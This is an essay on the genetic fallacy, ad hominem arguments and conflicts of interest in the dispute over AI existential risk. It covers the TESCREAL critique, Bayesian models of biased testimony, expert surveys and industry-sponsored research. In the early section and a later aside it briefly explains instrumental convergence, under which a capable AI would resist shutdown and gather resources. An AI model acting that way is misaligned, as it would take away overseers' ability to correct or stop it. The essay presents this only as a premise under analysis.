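# The genetic fallacy and conflicts of interest in the dispute over AI risk

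## When attacking the source of a claim is a fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false or unsupported merely from how people came to believe it. Accusations of it are common in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace both the drive to build human-level AI and the fear of it to TESCREAL, their acronym for a family of ideologies that they say descends from eugenics. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog essay responding to a Twitter thread by Torres, dismisses this approach as "amorphous smears and the genetic fallacy". The objection is right about one conclusion that critics sometimes draw from this history, but wrong about several others.

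People who warn of existential risk from AI mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reduces their case to three premises. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires. The second is that people could build one in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless the builders align the machine's goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. The third premise is partly supported by the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, so it would resist people who tried to switch it off.

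The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have given this warning, as have the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the heads of leading AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. But the critics can point to a recognisable community, because many of those who work on the problem full time come out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and is a major funder of work on AI risk. Some also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is an important moral priority or, in strong versions, the most important one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that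 many longtermists rank AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

### How a belief arose and what supports it

Writers on logic often credit the name "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). Cohen and Nagel's target was somewhat different from today's, as they objected to substituting the history of a science or an institution for a logical analysis of it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms philosophers still use here, distinguishing the context of discovery (how someone hit on an idea) from the context of justification (what supports it). The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for the ring, but it also doesn't weaken the evidence chemists rely on,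 which comes from how benzene reacts and from later measurements of the molecule.

The word "merely" in the definition matters because a belief's origin can sometimes show that the belief is unjustified. Suppose an inspector's only reason for believing that a bridge is safe is that a coin landed heads. Learning this shows that the belief is unjustified, but not that the bridge is unsafe. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. To debunk a belief in AI risk, a critic would have to show that the cause of the belief was unreliable and that the belief has no independent support. Showing the second would require assessing the arguments about AI.

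An ad hominem answers a claim or argument by pointing to facts about the person who makes it. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) is a standard treatment, held that such replies are sometimes reasonable. The abusive form attacks character, which is fair when character is at issue, as when a lawyer shows that a witness has lied before. Many textbooks use "circumstantial" for any appeal to a person's interests or position. Walton used the word only for a conflict between what people argue and their own conduct or circumstances, and he treated the charge of bias separately. A charge of bias can reduce the weight of someone's word, and it gives a reason to examine the argument more closely. It becomes a fallacy when a critic uses it to dismiss the argument without examining it. Tu quoque ("you too") turns an accusation back on the accuser. A child whose parent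 smokes can fairly ask whether the parent believes their own lecture about smoking, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless, because the medical evidence does not depend on the parent's habits.

All of these appear in the AI dispute. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the beliefs behind the race to superhuman AI as "cult-like". The label alone could be plain abuse or, if the believers really do shut out contrary evidence, a claim about their reliability. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes online accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign and conclude that the concerns have no basis in reality. A charge of bias cannot support that conclusion. Johnston responds largely by tracing the industry insiders and political groups that promote those accounts. This information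 is useful for deciding whether to trust the accounts, but it is not evidence about AI.

Häggström applies the method to critics of AI risk. After arguing that the risk is real, he suggests that ethicists who lean towards identity politics find it hard to make sense of a danger that kills everyone alike. He labels this speculation, and he is right to put it after the argument. But the explanation assumes that the critics are mistaken, so it gives readers who weren't persuaded by the argument no further reason to believe the risk is real.

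### Arguments and testimony

Anyone can check an argument that is laid out in full, no matter who wrote it. If a lobbyist adds up a column of figures, the lobbyist's pay doesn't affect whether the sum is correct. Testimony is different because the hearer is asked to accept it on the speaker's word. When the same lobbyist reports that unpublished tests found a product safe, the lobbyist's pay and record are among the few things the hearer can use to judge the claim.

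The case for AI risk combines reasoning that readers can check themselves with claims they must take partly on trust. Häggström's argument that superhuman machines are possible is of the first kind. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and that it would be strange if that search had happened to find the best possible mind. To support the claim that such machines are near, he cites forecasts and a growing consensus at and around the leading AI labs. Few readers can reconstruct those forecasts, and the people in the labs have a stake in the answer. Facts about these people are therefore relevant to how much weight to give the premise about timing, but not to whether the conclusion follows from the premises. How much to discount their judgment depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliably someone has judged the direct evidence.

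### The TESCREAL critique

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan defines the less familiar terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians want to settle space and create or become "posthuman" minds. Cosmism is nearly the same as Extropianism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalism here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.

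Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Going by the summary that Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it runs roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies have close ties to it, so the whole bundle shares an ancestry that goes back to the first wave of eugenics.
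2. The communities still overlap. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, for example, fall into several of the categories.
3. The ideologies share a religious-looking picture of the future, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, brings either utopia or doom.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the older eugenicists survive in these communities, as statements by leading figures and a preoccupation with IQ show.
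5. Billionaires drawn to the ideologies or their vision have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and this has motivated much of the funding and research aimed at AGI.
6. A system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design proper tests for a system with no defined use. Building one also does harm now, to workers, to the environment and to marginalised groups.
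7. Talk of safety and existential risk lets the companies escape accountability for that harm.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to AGI is a vehicle for eugenic ideals and that researchers should build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead. Their argument has no premise about how likely AI is to kill everyone, and an engineer who had never heard of eugenics could assess their point about testing. It is therefore too quick to call the whole paper a genetic fallacy.

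The ancestry itself is open to dispute. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a movement does not inherit guilt, and so does not become eugenicist by mixing with another movement whose name a eugenicist coined. The essay traces effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. It adds that anyone can discredit anything by inventing a category that contains both it and something bad, as when an opponent of democracy groups it with fascism and communism under the label "Demotism". These objections seriously weaken the inference from old eugenics to present attitudes, but they do not address the direct evidence of those attitudes (the quoted statements and the interest in IQ), which has to be judged separately. The abstract of *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute, also says that the attitudes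 result in systems that harm marginalised groups. That causal claim needs evidence about how the systems came to do harm as well as about what their builders think.

Some people do use the critique fallaciously. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human goals. The history is relevant to moral legitimacy, which depends partly on who set the priorities and for whose benefit. But intellectual legitimacy depends on whether the reasons are good. Even if a eugenicist had thought up every premise in Häggström's list, that would not change how dangerous a badly aligned machine would be.

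The history is most useful for examining how the risk is defined. Torres, writing in 2023 in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, points out that in the technical sense an existential risk is anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential. Bostrom once described this potential as reaching nearly the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. Someone who uses the term but does not want that future has accepted a value judgement along with a seemingly neutral term, and asking where the term came from is a good way to notice this. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity whose future the movement imagines does not include Black and marginalised people. If that is right, it is a serious objection to how the field chooses its problems, but it has no bearing on the odds of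 extinction.

Torres distinguishes criticizing the source of a claim from criticizing the claim. The same article grants that everyone should care about extinction in the ordinary sense, then argues separately that the danger is implausible. Torres says that nobody has given a believable account of how an AGI could kill every human being, that appealing to powers beyond our understanding makes the claim unintelligible, and that multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes would justify any absurdity. Defenders of AI risk cannot dismiss these arguments as a genetic fallacy, but they have answers to some of them. Brennan replies to the last that people who worry about AI mostly expect it well before 2100 and are not acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. The same distinction applies to Torres's own background. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres reports having been an active member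 of the movement from 2009 to 2019. That makes Torres a better-informed witness to what its members believe, and perhaps a less detached one, but it doesn't affect whether the argument about tiny probabilities is sound.

Brennan spends most of the essay arguing that Torres has not shown these communities doing anything extreme. Brennan's briefer point that people can accept the argument about AI without the ideologies is more relevant to the risk itself. Brennan writes that it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and Extropianism. Häggström's three premises support this point, since none mentions space settlement, digital minds or the value of people not yet born. Someone who cares only about relatives now alive could accept all three. Häggström has become less keen on longtermist arguments in public debate, because it is simpler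 to say that AI may kill us and our loved ones within years.

Still, one idea can influence another a good deal in practice even when the two are logically independent. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that AI is among the technologies that matter most to that future. Those assumptions are close to the premises of the risk argument. Someone who has spent years among people who share them may find the premises more obvious than they are, which is a reason for an outsider to examine them with some care.

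### A claim about effects

Another common complaint is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. This complaint is about the effects of such talk, whatever its origin, and evidence about laws, money and attention could settle it. The complaint could be true even if the risk is real. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

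In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from present harms. They draw on a *Nature* editorial, remarks by Gebru and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, among other sources. The argument's premises are that the talk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from present harms. They ask whether each effect occurs, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

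| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both | Not shown; money could go to present and future problems |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and urge self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement on AI risk | Probably not; executives already had power and resources | It could, but the talk also strengthens the case for regulation |
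| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence; in 2024 Google publicly withdrew an image tool over biased output | Companies seem to use other strategies, such as agreements that silence staff | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Apparently not; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way; he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

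Swoboda and colleagues also argue that distraction does not follow from the effects, because attention is not always a fixed sum, though they accept that some distraction and some trade-offs are possible. They judge the complaint "largely unsupported". Häggström is more cautious, based on some of the same evidence. Indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics rose in 2023, after warnings of extinction filled the news, and in an experiment by Friedrich (2023) people who encountered AI-safety concerns first gave more support to work on present problems. But the release of ChatGPT and its successor could have raised interest in everything to do with AI, and AI ethics might have gained even more without the competition.

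One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The paper lists this affiliation under his name but has no separate statement of competing interests, and its conclusion favors his employer's position. Readers can still check most of the argument without trusting him. The conclusion clearly follows from the premises, so they only need to check whether the premises are true. The bills, the veto and the withdrawn image tool are public record.

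The reconstructed argument also has weaknesses. Agreements that stopped OpenAI's employees from talking to regulators are weak evidence of what the company chose to emphasise in public. One governor and one presidential order are a small sample of politicians, and the evidence stops in 2024. The *Nature* editorial also complained that a narrow group of technologists was shutting out other voices. That complaint would stand even if attention to present harms had doubled, but the reconstruction treats the exclusion only as a cause of distraction from those harms.

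Other parts of the paper depend on trust. Swoboda and colleagues write that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk drives investment, and readers have to trust that they looked for it. They also chose the examples. On those points it is fair to ask where Uuk works, and equally fair to note that his six co-authors list posts at universities, a business school and a military academy.

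## How far a non-expert should discount an interested source

A reader who learns where Uuk works has a reason to put less weight on the parts of the paper that depend on trust. There is no formula for how much less, but philosophers who study evidence have worked out a good deal about what such a discount can do and what its limits are.

### Higher-order evidence

*Higher-Order Evidence*, by the philosopher Christensen (2010), gives a standard example of such evidence. A medical resident diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment and then hears from a nurse that she herself has been awake for 36 hours. She knows that tired people make mistakes, so she should be less confident in the diagnosis until she has rechecked it, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

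In another of Christensen's cases, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug severely impairs this kind of reasoning in 80% of people but leaves them feeling normal. Christensen argues that the solver should lose confidence even if they are immune and reasoned perfectly. Their reasons for the answer are still conclusive, but they must set them at least partly aside because they cannot tell whether they are judging them properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists bias alongside drugs and fatigue as a source of this kind of doubt.

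Evidence that a claim is false differs from evidence that removes a reason to believe it, a distinction that the philosopher John Pollock did much to develop. Suppose a blood test suggests that a patient has an infection. A negative result from a better test would be evidence that there is no infection. If the laboratory instead admits to mixing up the samples, the first result is no longer evidence either way, and the patient may still be infected. For someone relying on a source's word, a conflict of interest is like a milder version of the mix-up. It weakens one reason for believing the claim and leaves the hearer closer to what they would have thought if the source had said nothing.

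Higher-order evidence also matters more to some people than to others. A rested colleague who has examined the same patient has no reason to change her mind when she hears how long the resident has been awake. Evidence that money has biased an AI researcher likewise matters to that researcher and to everyone who relies on the researcher's judgment, but much less to someone who has independently assessed the evidence on AI risk.

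Some philosophers have doubted that facts about people should count for much once the first-order evidence (the evidence on the question itself) is in. Thomas Kelly argued in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005) that disagreement with equally capable people is not in itself a good reason for doubt, so whoever judged the shared evidence correctly may stay confident. He noticed that many people he respected rejected this thesis, and held that their disagreement was no good reason to doubt it either. Christensen discusses another of Kelly's points, in which Alice reaches a conclusion and tells Ben, who has the same evidence. Alice should not count her own belief as further support, so it seems odd for Ben to count it. Christensen replies that Alice's opinion lets Ben check his thinking, but Alice cannot use it to check her own. By 2010, in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*,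 Kelly had moved to a view that counts both the first-order evidence and the facts about people. His early view would help few non-experts anyway, because someone who cannot assess the first-order evidence has no correct judgment of it to stand by.

### A model of a biased source

A small calculation shows how bias weakens testimony. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. Let H be some claim, and let b be the probability that a source asserts H whatever the truth. Otherwise the source goes by the evidence, and asserts H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The weight of the assertion is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing it if H is true divided by the probability of hearing it if H is false:

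[b + (1 − b) × 0.8] / [b + (1 − b) × 0.2]

By Bayes' theorem, the hearer multiplies the odds on H by this ratio. In this case, the hearer starts with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4.

| What the hearer learns | Likelihood ratio | New credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased source asserts H (b = 0) | 4 | 0.50 |
| A partly biased source asserts H (b = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.27 |
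| A wholly biased source asserts H (b = 1) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Three sources with separate, independent biases assert H (b = 0.5 each) | 3.375 | 0.46 |
| Three sources assert H, and one shared bias may move them all (b = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| A source biased towards denying H asserts it (b = 0.5) | 4 | 0.50 |

However biased the source, the hearer's credence in H never falls below its starting value of 0.20. If a paid spokesman would assert H in any circumstances, his assertion leaves the credence at 0.20. The bias therefore doesn't justify a critic in moving from "they would say that anyway" to "so it is probably false".

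Three sources with separate biases are worth almost as much as one unbiased source, but three with a shared bias are worth no more than one of them alone. The exact match between three and one is a coincidence of the numbers in the table, where two sources with a shared bias give a ratio of 1.58 and ten give only 1.11. Ten honest but fallible judges would rarely all assert the same thing, so when ten sources do, the hearer should suspect that the bias produced the agreement. The philosopher Goldman (2001) proved a related result in *Experts*, that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if it is just as likely when H is false as when H is true. His plainest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that counting the followers is pointless.

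The last row is a statement against interest. A source biased towards denying H will assert it only when the bias is not operating, so the bias makes such statements rarer but no weaker as evidence. Warnings from AI companies may not qualify. They could invite regulation and frighten customers, but a warning that a product could take over the world also makes it sound powerful, and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. When it is unclear which way a source's interests point, the hearer cannot give its statement the full ratio of 4. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are closer to a clear statement against interest, because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely and they cast doubt on the value of his life's work.

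The model leaves out selective reporting, which can mislead without a single false statement. Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug, and each comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. The company publishes one favourable result if it has any. If the drug is useless, the company will still have a favourable result to publish about 67% of the time, so the published trial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4. The model also leaves out the quality of a source's arguments. If a well-funded advocate produces only weak arguments after a long search, a hearer may reasonably end up with a credence below 0.20, because the advocate would probably have used better arguments if they existed. The failed search lowers the credence, and the bias matters only because it explains why the advocate searched so hard.

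### Choosing between experts

To apply the model to a real person, a hearer needs some idea of how reliable and how biased that person is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree.

1. The experts' arguments. A novice can seldom check the technical premises, but can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back.
2. The agreement of other experts, which adds weight only so far as they have judged independently.
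3. Assessments by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials.
4. Interests and biases. A novice with excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other and nothing else to go on should put more trust in the unbiased one.
5. Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best guide. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

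Goldman regards a bias across a whole field as a bigger problem than one expert's pay, because outsiders have more trouble seeing it. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence, and if they all do, their agreement gives outsiders little reason to trust their conclusions.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes criteria that citizens with a high school education and access to the web can use to judge a scientist's expertise, honesty and responsibility. For expertise, she gives a scale of eight levels, from laypeople to scientists who lead the field in question. Her warning signs of dishonesty start with conflicts of interest and include faked data, cherry-picked statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Responsible scientists answer to other researchers, so it counts against a scientist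 to avoid peer review, go to the press before making the case to experts, or repeat a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Anderson says citizens should then look for a consensus among the scientists who meet these criteria, and suspend judgment until there is one.

Anderson's test case is climate change, where she finds the consensus easy to discover. Experts disagree much more about AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Credentials don't settle the disagreement, because LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, which puts all three at the top of Anderson's ladder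 of expertise. That ladder may also be the wrong one to use, since someone can be superb at building AI and ordinary at forecasting its effects on the world.

Anderson's advice in such a case is to suspend judgment. That is sensible when deciding whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but it does not justify acting as if there were no danger. Someone who has suspended judgment about whether a bridge is safe would still want it inspected before driving over it.

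Track records help less than Goldman would hope. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of AI risk concern events that have never happened and that there is no standard method for making them. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. People can check earlier and smaller predictions, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for Yudkowsky. It argues that in the early and mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident of a "fast take-off", a sudden leap to AI far beyond human ability, because the arguments for one had significant gaps. After readers commented, the author wanted to qualify or drop another of the essay's examples, so even judging a track record can take some expertise. A forecaster could also be right about how quickly AI improves but wrong about whether it would turn on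 people.

People who work on AI safety would lose grants, jobs and standing if the risk turned out to be negligible. People at AI companies would lose a lot of money if governments took the risk seriously enough to stop them, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he put the risk below 1% in 2023. Many safety researchers share funders, reading lists and friends, and colleagues at an AI company share an employer, so counting how many people in either group agree overstates the evidence, as the shared-bias row of the table suggests.

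Anderson's test of whether someone responds to refutations is probably the most useful one here, because a reader can apply it without knowing who is right. A critic fails it by repeating that the worry depends on a tiny probability without addressing the reply that most worried people think the probability is large. So does someone who argues that the risk is real but restates the three premises whenever asked how a machine would actually kill everyone.

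### Field's survey of AI experts

If some experts dismiss the risk without having encountered the arguments for it, a non-expert should give their dismissal less weight. Field (2025) looked for evidence of such dismissals in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth, a news story that did not mention existential risk, served as a baseline. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

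Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks. Field found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Many respondents did not know the safety literature, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

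Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes a little further and cites the survey as showing that disagreement follows partly from exposure to the key ideas. The data do not establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Opinion may also affect knowledge, since people who find the subject silly are unlikely to read up on it. The readings had no statistically significant effect on opinion, which counts somewhat against Field's suggestion, though five minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

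Anderson asks whether a survey's wording was loaded, whether only real experts took part and whether the sample was representative. These questions expose further problems. Only about one in ten people replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. A year of professional experience was enough to qualify. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Some answers are also out of date. At the time, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but AI has advanced so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to what experts think now.

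Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey and had Field as a fellow. A programme that supports AI safety research has an interest in the finding that sceptics have not done the reading, so Field's interpretation deserves some discount. Field also reported that the readings changed few minds, and that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Neither finding helps the fellowship's cause, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding produced them.

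### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) offers an alternative to judging a claim by who makes it. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each assert something surprising about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist more. But if both give full, equally good technical arguments and their references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears for a listener who can follow the arguments.

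Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If all you know is that it is night, there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and hearing that it is also night changes nothing. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. Arguments stand between truth and expert opinion in a similar way: true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. Someone who has the whole argument therefore learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

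P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The equation is correct if the argument contains everything in the expert's opinion that bears on the truth. Yudkowsky concedes that no argument quite does this in practice. A better authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and may judge the strength of a step in the argument by intuition acquired over thirty years.

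A non-expert is usually much further from the ideal. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. Even when every step checks out, the source still matters, because its interests can affect which arguments reach the reader, and something important may be missing. Readers also can't safely rely on the feeling of having understood, since Christensen's drugged subjects felt sure of their answers too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for a novice to choose between experts by assessing the issue directly.

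At the other extreme, some philosophers say that a layperson should adopt an authority's view and replace all their own reasons with the fact that the authority holds it. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls this position preemptionism and argues against it. Preemptionism would be little help in the dispute over AI risk anyway, because there are authorities on both sides.

Yudkowsky's principle is more useful when applied to one step of an argument at a time. Most readers can see why a machine with a goal might resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and it makes no difference who first pointed this out. Whether real AI systems pursue goals in this way is partly a technical question, and there the source matters again. Critics with the opposite interest have an incentive to look for what the argument's defenders omitted, so reading both sides makes up for some of what a non-expert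 cannot check alone.

### Discounting only one side

A non-expert can go wrong by discounting sources selectively. Anderson describes what researchers call cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks by one's cultural values and to distrust experts whose testimony is inconvenient for those values. Someone who dislikes Silicon Valley may dismiss every warning from an AI company as hype without asking what the company's critics stand to gain. An admirer of the safety movement may bring up LeCun's salary but forget the movement's own funders.

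In the model, discounting only one side can change a hearer's conclusion considerably. Suppose one source asserts H and another denies it, each with a bias of 0.5 towards its own side. A hearer who starts at 0.20 and discounts both statements stays at 0.20. One who discounts only the denial ends up at 0.40, and one who discounts only the assertion ends up at about 0.09. The last two could each defend the one discount they made.

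A hearer can guard against this by deciding how much each kind of stake should count before looking at which side has it. An executive with a fortune in AI shares may well deserve a larger discount than a researcher living on a foundation grant, but the hearer should discount both.

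## Conflicts of interest in AI research and philosophy

A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or other, that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. A judge whose brother owns the company on trial has one even if she rules fairly, so pointing it out does not accuse her of bias. Her sincerity doesn't remove the conflict, since people seldom notice their own biases. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that even small favours incline people to return them, and that this need not show a lack of integrity.

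Learning that an AI researcher has a conflict of interest doesn't show whether the researcher is biased, or by how much. To decide how much to discount the researcher's claims, a reader needs some idea of how such conflicts usually affect research.

### What sponsorship does to findings

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials disclose who funded the trial, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. The largest comparison is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. In the table, a risk ratio above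 1 means that the outcome was more common in the industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
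| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies do. Even if sponsorship causes the whole gap, roughly four in five of the favourable sponsored results would have appeared anyway, so a reader who discarded them all would lose a lot of good information. Sponsorship may cause less than the whole gap, because companies presumably prefer to test products they expect to work. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

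The most important finding for other fields is that the sponsored studies did no worse than the others on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they left out outcomes. The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A careful reader who judged each study only by its stated methods would therefore have missed whatever caused the gap.

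The effect of industry funding is not uniform. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found that the drugs appeared less effective in studies with industry money. Yet the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 of those studies, compared with 21 of 28 without industry money. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the last row of the table, where sponsored authors more often drew conclusions that didn't match their results.

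### How honest papers can add up to a skewed field

A sponsor can also skew a field without changing anyone's findings. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe one way this happens, called industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product. The money helps those researchers publish more, win promotion and train students who work the same way. Holman and Bruner's main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Manufacturers supported researchers who measured success by whether the irregular beats stopped, and the drugs did stop them. A later trial that counted deaths found that some of the drugs were killing patients.

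A company can shift the balance of published findings by funding some researchers to publish more. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product is harmful. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. If each publishes one paper, half of the papers report harm. If a company then pays for the second group to publish three papers each, the share falls to 35%, although no researcher has changed a method or misreported a result.

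Companies can also choose which real results to pass on. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner model this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), where a propagandist shares with policy makers only the real studies that, by chance, support the wrong conclusion. Policy makers who hear from more independent scientists do better in the model, because the propagandist then needs more evidence to outweigh theirs.

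A third technique is to pay for sound research on something else. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial distraction. Tobacco companies promoted research on the real link between asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The article also describes how a company can tilt a study through its design. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of whether Facebook improves well-being. In their later work with academics on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The raw p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Both thresholds are defensible, but a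 reader who saw only one study would have no reason to suspect a double standard.

The follow-up *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West et al., 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's required disclosure period. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, while only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Papers with ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work, which is the pattern that industrial distraction would produce.

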